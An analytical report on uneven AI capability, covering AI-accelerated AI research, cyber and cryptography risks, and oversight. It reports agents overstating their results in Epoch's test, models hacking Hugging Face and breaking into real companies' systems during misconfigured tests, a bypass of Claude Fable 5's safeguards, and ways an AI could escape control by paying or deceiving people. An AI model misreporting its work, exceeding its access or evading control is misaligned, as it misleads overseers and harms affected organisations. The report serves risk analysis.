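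Journals and conferences now have to handle many more submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 for each of its two previous editions, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

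The committee allows each author at most five submissions and publishes them all with the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Authors must also explain each paper in a video, which tests whether they understand it. Nobody needed a separate test when writing a correct proof was good evidence of understanding. Lean could do much of the work of finding errors, but reviewers would still have to decide which of 1,665 papers are worth reading.

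Hiring committees face the same difficulty. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of professors has urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

### Which sciences can a spike change alone?

A spike in AI capability can transform a field by itself when people can check its results quickly and use them without waiting for another slow step. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science meet the first condition best, and they largely meet the second because a correct proof is much of what researchers in those fields want. The same applies to finding weaknesses in cryptography, where an attack either works or fails. Weather forecasting also qualifies, although it depends on instruments and institutions built long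 before AI. Biology qualifies only for particular steps, such as predicting a protein's shape, and medicine as a whole does not.

AI can work on the mathematics of physics, but Defector notes that experiments have to decide between theories that are equally consistent. Some theoretical work is also hard for AI, since an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

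People disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. Williams says the skill may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes improving AI itself.

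Yudkowsky's condition is too weak for most of science, because a definite test can be slow. A trial can show definitively whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but it may take five years and thousands of patients, while a computer can check a proof in minutes and a model can try again immediately. AI would speed up medicine far more if it could replace some of these trials with a quick test that doctors had good reason to trust, but researchers would first need trials to show that the quick test predicts what happens to patients.

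## Can AI that is strong mainly at coding speed up AI research?

AI that writes code well already speeds up AI research. In October 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI. People still choose the questions and judge the results, and AI agents have done badly when researchers asked them to do original work alone.

AI research matters more than any other field to the question of whether AI must be general to have large effects, because AI that is strong at AI research could produce better AI, including AI without today's weaknesses. A system that was strong at little else could then start a process that ended in a general one. Jones and Tonetti's growth model has a similar loop, in which ideas lead to automation and automation leads to more ideas. The strongest version of such a loop is recursive self-improvement,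 in which AI builds a better successor without human help and the successor does the same.

### From code to missing abilities

The argument has four steps. AI writes code, which lets researchers run experiments faster. More experiments lead to better training methods, and better methods give AI the abilities it lacks. Each step also depends on something other than coding.

Coding can matter this much only if software is a large part of the work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that a great deal of AI research and engineering is software work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees, and adds in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too. Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Its share of the total work could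 be different, because someone also has to decide what to build and whether it is good enough.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more useful figures, for research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. "Strong at coding" is therefore too broad, though the communication tasks may have been easier.

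Faster experiments require computing power, and the results of small experiments have to hold in large ones. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that Andrej Karpathy left running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, a pace that would be impossible if each experiment meant training a leading model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 longer runs, by 18 models, on a contest to train a small model quickly. The company has no strong conviction that methods found this way would work at full scale.

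Developing better training methods takes ideas as well as experiments. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that AI development could be automated without any general agent. Developers already divide the work into tasks such as proposing designs, collecting data, training models and testing them. Drexler suggested that a specialised AI service could do each task, and that some services would develop new services. If a customer needed an ability that no existing service had, the system could build a new service to provide it. The services would then be general as a group, though not individually,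 and they would improve AI technology without any single system rewriting itself.

If Drexler is right, the capability floor of an individual system matters much less than whether some service or person can do each essential step. A list from Epoch AI could help answer this question. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

One objection is that research is hard to divide up, because the person interpreting an experiment needs to know why it was run. The industry has also developed differently from what Drexler described, since the same few models now write code, prove theorems and design proteins. But companies run many copies of these models in different roles, which is fairly close to a set of services. A recent experiment in automated research suggests that the copies don't work well together.

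### Two tests of original research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPUs for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

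They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' judgment was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors', and dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had correctly identified their papers as not good enough.

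The agents could also ask another AI to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. In Drexler's terms, the reviewing service worked tolerably well, and the failure was in the service that should have acted on the reviews. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. They can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers were bad and the reviewer might have rejected good ones too.

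Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to Claude. But stronger models have come out since.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

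The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because Epoch chose a method that had worked, which leaves out the human ideas that failed before it. A fairer test would give human teams the same question and the same budget. Still, a laboratory that relied on these agents for new methods would have made very little progress, and might have thought it had made more if it had trusted the agents' reports.

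### How much faster is Anthropic working?

The two tests leave people out, whereas laboratories combine AI's engineering with their own researchers' judgment. To measure the effect of this combination, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* give METR's main estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports what the staff said about their own productivity.

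| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| Productivity that staff report with the best internal model | about 12 |

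METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Other causes probably mattered more at the start. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found signs of acceleration across the industry and linked them to models that reason at length before answering. People invented that technique, and it could have raised scores without AI doing any research. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree may have started Anthropic's acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

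Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing other companies how to speed up. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but thinks it is hard to say by how much.

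A doubling is therefore a reasonable best guess, though a much smaller effect is possible. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, the kind that AI already does best. The figures could be the same even if AI were improving slowly, or not at all, at the tasks it does badly.

### Judgment and computing power as limits

The gap between a 12-fold gain in productivity and a doubled pace gives a rough idea of how much of the research process AI has not sped up. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. If it did this by making one part of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged, that part would originally have taken a little under half of the time. Even if AI then did that part instantly, research would be only about 1.9 times as fast as without AI.

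By this estimate, better coding alone would add almost nothing, and further acceleration has to come from the other half of the work, which includes research judgment and waiting for training runs to finish. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls, and METR's earlier trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. If the true productivity gain is only threefold, AI is helping with about two-thirds of the work, and doing that part instantly would make research three times as fast as it was without AI.

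Computing power could be a tighter limit. The weak-link formula for the economy also applies to a laboratory whose two inputs are researchers' work and computing. If each accounts for half of the costs and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited free AI researchers would at most double the pace of research. With an elasticity of 0.25, they would raise it by only 26%. The bottom of METR's range would fit the lower elasticity, but its central estimate is hard to reconcile with it unless AI is also helping Anthropic get more out of each chip.

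OpenAI's researchers also seem to regard computing power as scarce. The company asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. If they meant it, losing 30% of the computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of their colleagues. The agents also use a lot of computing power. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October.

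METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop further progress within a year, but it is not confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more information. Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the longer run. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, because each further improvement in AI is harder to find.

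These views are compatible. Suppose each improvement in AI makes it better at research, which leads to a further improvement one-fifth as large. The further improvements keep shrinking, and together they add only 25% to whatever people and new chips contribute. If each improvement were one-tenth as large as the last, they would add 11%. Such a loop could speed up research for years without causing runaway growth. Running more agents may not strengthen the loop much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mainly solve more problems at once and help much less with harder ones.

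Naam acknowledges that forecasters have underestimated this kind of progress before. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year.

### Would automated research fill every gap?

Toner doubts what she considers a standard reason for thinking that jaggedness will disappear: once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. She allows that this may be right, but more AI researchers would not automatically remove the causes of unevenness she describes, such as unwritten knowledge and hostile opponents.

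The best reply is that researchers can work on any gap in AI's abilities that they can measure. They can build a test, generate practice problems and train models on them, and AI makes each step easier. Scores on visual puzzles rose quickly once laboratories cared about them. By this argument, even an AI that is poor at research could fill many gaps by trying thousands of variations and keeping what works.

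That is convincing for a weakness such as counting objects in pictures, where a program can produce any number of examples with known answers. It is less convincing where the hard part is designing the test, since METR rates even recent models as only borderline at this. An AI that can't tell a good test from a bad one may raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

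Some gaps would also take time to close however clever the researcher was. A robot, for example, has to practise on real objects or a very good simulation of them. Lasting memory probably needs a new method, and the models in Epoch's test failed to invent new methods. Automated research would therefore probably close the measurable gaps first, which could make AI more uneven for a while.

### What would show that the loop has closed?

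AI companies' own thresholds do not settle this question. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared this threshold met because of what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

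A good enough tool could double the pace of AI research while people remained essential, so a doubled pace would not mean that AI can do the research without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that today's AI cannot build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. In an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

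A convincing demonstration would start with one model and a fixed amount of computing power. The model would have to train a better successor without people choosing the experiments. That successor would have to do the same, and the improvements could not shrink from one generation to the next. Showing that this process also fills gaps in the models' abilities would require outside experts to find the later models better at kinds of work for which the first model had no test.

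The clearest experiment would be full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", so a responsible laboratory might refuse to run it. Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with many more unpublished papers could provide safer evidence. If the papers' original authors began to accept the agents' work regularly, judgment would no longer be the main obstacle. A laboratory could also publish how fast its models improved while its staff and computing power stayed the same.

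## Can AI do catastrophic or strategic harm without general ability?

AI that is very good at hacking could do enormous damage despite being poor at most other work, especially if a person supplies the abilities it lacks. Escaping human control for long would take much broader abilities, so AI's current weaknesses give more protection against that. The evidence is strongest in computer security, where AI has helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

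### Breaking one link

Jones argues that weak links, which slow economic growth and delay AI's benefits, also make an economy easier to damage, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one. In an interview written up by McDowell (2026), he compares this to a chain of 20 links, which becomes useless if any one breaks. His examples are hacking the electricity grid and wiping out bank balances.

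Jones at first found his growth simulations reassuring, because they suggested people would have 20 or 30 years to adapt. He became more worried when he realised that the harms could come sooner than the benefits.

Under the growth formula, losing most of a task can lower output far more than an unlimited supply would raise it. For example, if a task makes up 5% of an economy's costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, an unlimited supply of the task would raise output by about 5%, while losing 90% of it would cut output by 31%. Real economies have spares, however, and a bank with good backups could restore its customers' balances, so the harm from an attack depends on how long repairs take.

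An attacker can also try many targets. With a 5% chance of success against each of 50 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To bring that chance below 10%, the defenders would have to cut the attacker's chance of success against each target to about 0.2%.

Targets are rarely independent, though. If all 50 run the same software, an attacker might get into either all of them or none. The chance of any success could then be as low as 5%, but a success would be 50 times as large as breaching a single target.

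### Attacks that need many skills

Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic acts, such as a biological attack, usually require reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together rather than a single narrow skill, so a rising capability floor may be a sign of growing danger. Even an AI that succeeds at each of an attack's ten required steps 80% of the time would complete the whole attack only about 11% of the time.

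But an attacker who tries this on 50 independent targets, with an 11% chance of success on each, is almost certain (99.7%) to succeed at least once. If failures are random, allowing three tries at each step also raises the success rate per step to 99.2%, and the rate for the whole attack to 92%. Having many steps therefore protects much better when a failed step alerts the defenders or uses up something scarce.

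A true valley protects better than ordinary unreliability, because retrying doesn't help. If the AI succeeds at one of the ten steps only 1% of the time, the whole attack will work about once in 750 attempts. But an accomplice who can do that step 80% of the time brings the success rate back to 11%. Ordinary software can sometimes fill the gap too, as a calculator does for a model that is bad at arithmetic.

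Criminals already combine their own abilities with AI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* covers 2025 cases of extortion, job fraud and the sale of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay).

If AI supplies a rare skill and the remaining steps need only common ones, many more people could attempt an attack, but AI adds few new attackers if the remaining steps need equally rare skills. Jones suggests that the world has managed nuclear weapons so far partly because very few parties have them, and he doubts that it could if eight billion people each had a "red button".

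### What AI can do in computer security

AI's hacking ability has grown about as fast as its ability to write software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 tasks. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. This time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process five times as much text, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so a standard test can greatly understate what an attacker with more money could do.

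AI can also carry out long attacks, at least in simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack, and the top models nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. A system that succeeded at each step 80% of the time and could not retry would complete only four steps on average before its first failure, so the leading models must be much more reliable than that or good at recovering from mistakes. But the simulation had no active defenders, so it did not test whether someone would have noticed the failed attempts.

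Software in everyday use is at risk too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a freely downloadable model produced working attacks on six Firefox browser releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the relevant security updates.

In cryptography, the first results concerned systems that nobody was yet relying on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. CyberScoop reports that a human researcher worked with the model on the HAWK result.

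By December, researchers testing unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement from the two companies (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

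Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls them a "significant threat". Both could be right, since a mathematical weakness may not yet allow a practical attack but still make it unwise to keep using a system. Outsiders cannot judge how close an attack is because the companies have withheld their methods.

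Cryptography also shows how a narrow ability could have strategic effects. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Upgrading a system now would not protect messages already copied from it. If an AI that was good at little besides mathematics enabled a government to read those messages, the government would gain a great deal, because it already employs people to interpret intelligence and act on it. Britain's codebreaking machines in the Second World War could do only one job, but thousands of people turned their output into useful intelligence.

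### How long can the leading companies keep these abilities to themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI can limit who uses their strongest models, but nobody can limit who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. The time open-weight models take to match the strongest restricted models is therefore a rough measure of how long a dangerous ability stays restricted.

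Open-weight models trail leading closed models by about half a year in cyber abilities. Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was about four months on narrow tasks and seven on the 32-step attack, which fits the argument that long attacks demand more than a single skill.

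If the length of cyber tasks that AI can handle still doubles every 5.7 months, open models that lag the leading models by six or seven months can handle tasks a little under half as long. That is a large difference in ability, but it leaves only six or seven months to prepare before open models can do what the leading models do now.

The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. The estimates come from different tests and models, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that open models are unusually weak at hacking.

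Open-weight models may also be more willing to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Agreeing to a task doesn't show that a model can do it well, but GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in these fields.

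The safeguards on closed models can fail. In June the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because someone had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have already stopped relying on restricted access. Uren (2026) reads them as believing that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious people.

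### Misuse

Deliberate misuse requires the least from AI, because a person supplies the goal, the judgment and often the money. The AI only has to be good at the steps the person cannot do or buy, and either willing to help or easy to trick into helping.

Today's AI is particularly well suited to hacking. The work is digital, so AI's weakness at physical tasks hardly matters, and a complete attack is easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme to see whether it works, while human experts still need to examine subtler results. An attacker can therefore discard an AI's failed attempts, as mathematicians can with failed proofs. Defenders have no equally simple way to show that a system has no weaknesses left.

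A biological attack would involve physical work. Jones worries that a terrorist could ask a future AI to design a deadly and highly contagious virus, though he acknowledges that this might also require a laboratory. Robots are still poor at unfamiliar physical work, so an attacker would need hands-on skill or help from someone who had it. Better scientific advice would make skilled attackers more dangerous and would help unskilled ones less, but how much less is uncertain because AI can also coach people through practical problems.

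### Accidents

An AI system can cause an accident without bad intentions if it has a strong ability, poor judgment about when to use it, and access to something that matters. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system may be superhuman in a narrow field but lack the common sense to act safely.

Two AI companies have had accidents like this. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies' systems during security tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It would probably have done no harm if it had been worse at hacking or had noticed the mistake.

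Jaggedness raises this risk because the model is better at acting than at judging its situation. Even without improving the model's judgment, developers can reduce the risk by checking that a test system has no connection to the outside world.

A harder case is an AI that designs a new material or energy source without foreseeing its danger. The invention might work as intended for years and then do great damage. People have made such inventions too. Chemists developed CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930, and researchers only recognised the threat to the ozone layer in 1974.

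One reply is that AI improves so quickly that its foresight would soon catch up. Another is that a powerful new technology usually takes years to build, which leaves time to test it. Both points make the danger less likely but don't rule it out. Some inventions may be easier to make than their harms are to foresee, so neither people nor AI would think of the right test. AI could also produce inventions faster than anyone can test them.

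Better foresight in the AI would not always prevent harm, because an organisation can ignore a warning. If an energy company uses AI to design a reactor and then dismisses its advice to wait, the company and the AI together are very good at invention but not cautious enough to use it safely. An AI that reliably recognised the limits of its own knowledge would help only if the people in charge listened to it.

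### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that is acting against their wishes. To stay out of control for long, a system would have to keep running, obtain computing power and respond to people's attempts to stop it. Failure at any of these could let people regain control, so the argument that a system must succeed at many steps is stronger here than for misuse.

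Morris and colleagues think that a highly jagged system may pose less risk of this kind than an evenly capable one, because it would depend on people to do what it can't. Current models lack lasting memory and show poor judgment on long projects, which supports this view. An AI that abandons a good research idea after one weak test would probably struggle to carry out a plan over several months while people worked against it.

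This protection is limited, because a system could pay people to do what it cannot, or deceive them into doing it. They would be less dependable than criminal accomplices, since people who discover that an AI has tricked them can stop. But the system could approach many people at once and would not need all of them to cooperate.

Jones treats loss of control as a separate danger from misuse and compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent alien species. That comparison assumes AI that is more capable than people in every area, so it fits possible future AI better than today's models.

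### Does jaggedness make AI safer?

Some people who worry about AI consider jaggedness good news, because a system with serious weaknesses still depends on people. Others think it brings danger sooner, because an AI could become a threat through one superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, long before it matched people at everything.

Part of this disagreement comes from holding different things fixed when comparing systems. If two systems have the same average ability, the more jagged one has higher spikes and deeper valleys, which makes it more useful to a criminal who can fill the gaps but less able to act alone. If they have the same capability floor, the more jagged one is better at some things and therefore more dangerous. If they have the same spikes, the more jagged one has deeper valleys, so it should be less able to escape control but more likely to cause accidents.

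The risk also depends on where the spikes are. The jaggedness index would treat a spike in hacking the same as an equally large spike in chess. Today's spikes include programming, mathematics and computer security, which is close to the most dangerous combination for cyberattacks. The valleys in memory, judgment and physical work are more reassuring about loss of control and about biological attacks by people without laboratory skills.

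That reassurance could fail if AI became unusually good at AI research. If AI no longer needed people's judgment to build its successors, the weaknesses of current models would be weak evidence of how risky the next ones are.

Nobody has a tested list of the abilities a catastrophe requires, so any weakness in an AI system may matter less than it seems. For example, a system that is bad at planning might not need a plan if one simple action did enough damage. It is therefore safer to rely on a weakness to prevent harms that clearly depend on the missing ability than to treat it as evidence that AI is harmless in general.

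### Can defences arrive first?

Toner argues that jaggedness makes it more urgent to develop defensive uses of AI. If all abilities improved together, it might make sense to wait for better AI before putting much effort into using it for cyberdefence, biodefence and safety research. If they improve unevenly, defensive uses could lag behind while offensive ones are already strong. She would push the defensive uses as hard as possible now, in the hope that AI becomes unusually good at them.

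Companies have adopted part of this approach in cybersecurity. By June, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to its restricted Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August, over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The companies call this period the "defenders' window". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their argument that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

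One difficulty with Toner's advice is that attackers and defenders often need the same ability. AI that finds flaws for a software company can find them for a criminal too, so improving it helps both. Her case is stronger for abilities that mainly help defenders, such as repairing flaws, testing the repairs and moving old systems to new cryptography.

Even when an ability helps both attackers and defenders, it matters who uses it first. HAWK was still a candidate for adoption when researchers weakened it in July. The same discovery ten years later could have exposed many systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is already replacing its old cryptography. His optimism depended on AI not also breaking all the replacements, and the December findings leave NIST's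 post-quantum standards intact.

The same reasoning is behind a dispute over whether to continue this research. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend it, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but a less persuasive one for building ever stronger tools to find them, because thieves could steal those tools and competitors could copy them.

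AI often cannot do the defenders' slowest step. In the Firefox case, the fixes existed but users had not received them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If open-weight models could reproduce the findings six or seven months after the December statement, that would be in June or July, just as the two companies were finishing. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment could take much longer to switch.

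That comparison is rough, because the lag in hacking may not apply to cryptography, and open models may need longer to match models that are still unreleased. But a foreign government could make the same discoveries in secret at any time.

Jones thinks society spends far too little on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. US officials commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so he calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. He acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much risk the money would remove, but he still considers it easy to justify spending a third of one percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion.

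The case for starting early is even stronger in biology. AI may soon design vaccines very quickly, but trials and manufacturing would still take time, and a contagious disease would spread in the meantime. Cleaner indoor air and protective masks would work against many diseases, including ones not yet identified, but people have to install the air-cleaning equipment and stockpile the masks before an outbreak starts.

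## How does uneven capability affect oversight?

People who oversee AI usually judge its overall ability from a test score or from using it. When capability is uneven, that judgment is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right or a particular ability is dangerous. Having a second AI model check the first helps less than it should, because models often share weaknesses. Oversight is much easier where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof, but most work can't be checked this way.

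### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans uses a bridge to explain the problem for ordinary users. The pylons stand for tasks that an AI system knows how to do, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. The bridge alternates between spans of two metres and eight metres, so an engineer who averages the spans gets five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span under their feet averages 6.8 metres. If they consider anything above six metres unsafe, they are right to stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is below that limit.

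Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders randomly along the line, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks. The AI knows the answers at scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and draws a straight line between neighbouring points to answer everything else. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

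σ² = d(X − d)/X

The error is 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8 and 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2. Averaged over a whole gap of length X, it is X/6. The average gap has a length of 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of length 1/λ.

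Using the AI gives a payoff of 1 − σ²/q, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and not using it gives zero. q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and small when they are harmful. Someone who can't tell which tasks fall in long gaps has to make one decision for all of them, and should use the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Gans combines λ and q into an index, R = 3λq, so the tipping point is at R = 1.

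The table shows the average payoffs that follow from the model's formulas. An AI that was always right would give a payoff of 1.

| R | Using AI for every task | Using AI only where its error is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At an R of 0.5, a user who trusted every answer would do far worse than one who never used the AI, but someone who knew where it was reliable would still benefit from it. That knowledge is most useful at the tipping point and almost useless once the AI is good enough to trust everywhere. The stakes matter as much as the model, since moving to a task where errors do four times as much harm has the same effect on R as the AI losing three-quarters of its knowledge.

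A better model's errors aren't necessarily more evenly spread. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to one metre and four metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the walker's distance. The four-metre spans are short enough to be safe, so improvement eventually solves the problem for a user with a fixed tolerance. Until then, a user who can't see the gaps gains nothing from a better model, because they still shouldn't use it. If they avoid it, they may not notice when it has become good enough.

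Spacing the existing pylons evenly would also make the bridge safe, without adding more. Every span would be five metres, and the cautious walker could cross. For an AI developer, this would mean working on the largest gaps in capability, even if the average score hardly changed.

The inspection paradox misleads people only if a test gives each gap the same weight. A test that sampled tasks as users meet them would give the right average. Real tests can err in either direction, since some researchers look for failures and others choose tasks that are easy to score. But users can't tell from even an accurate average which answers to trust, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the paradox.

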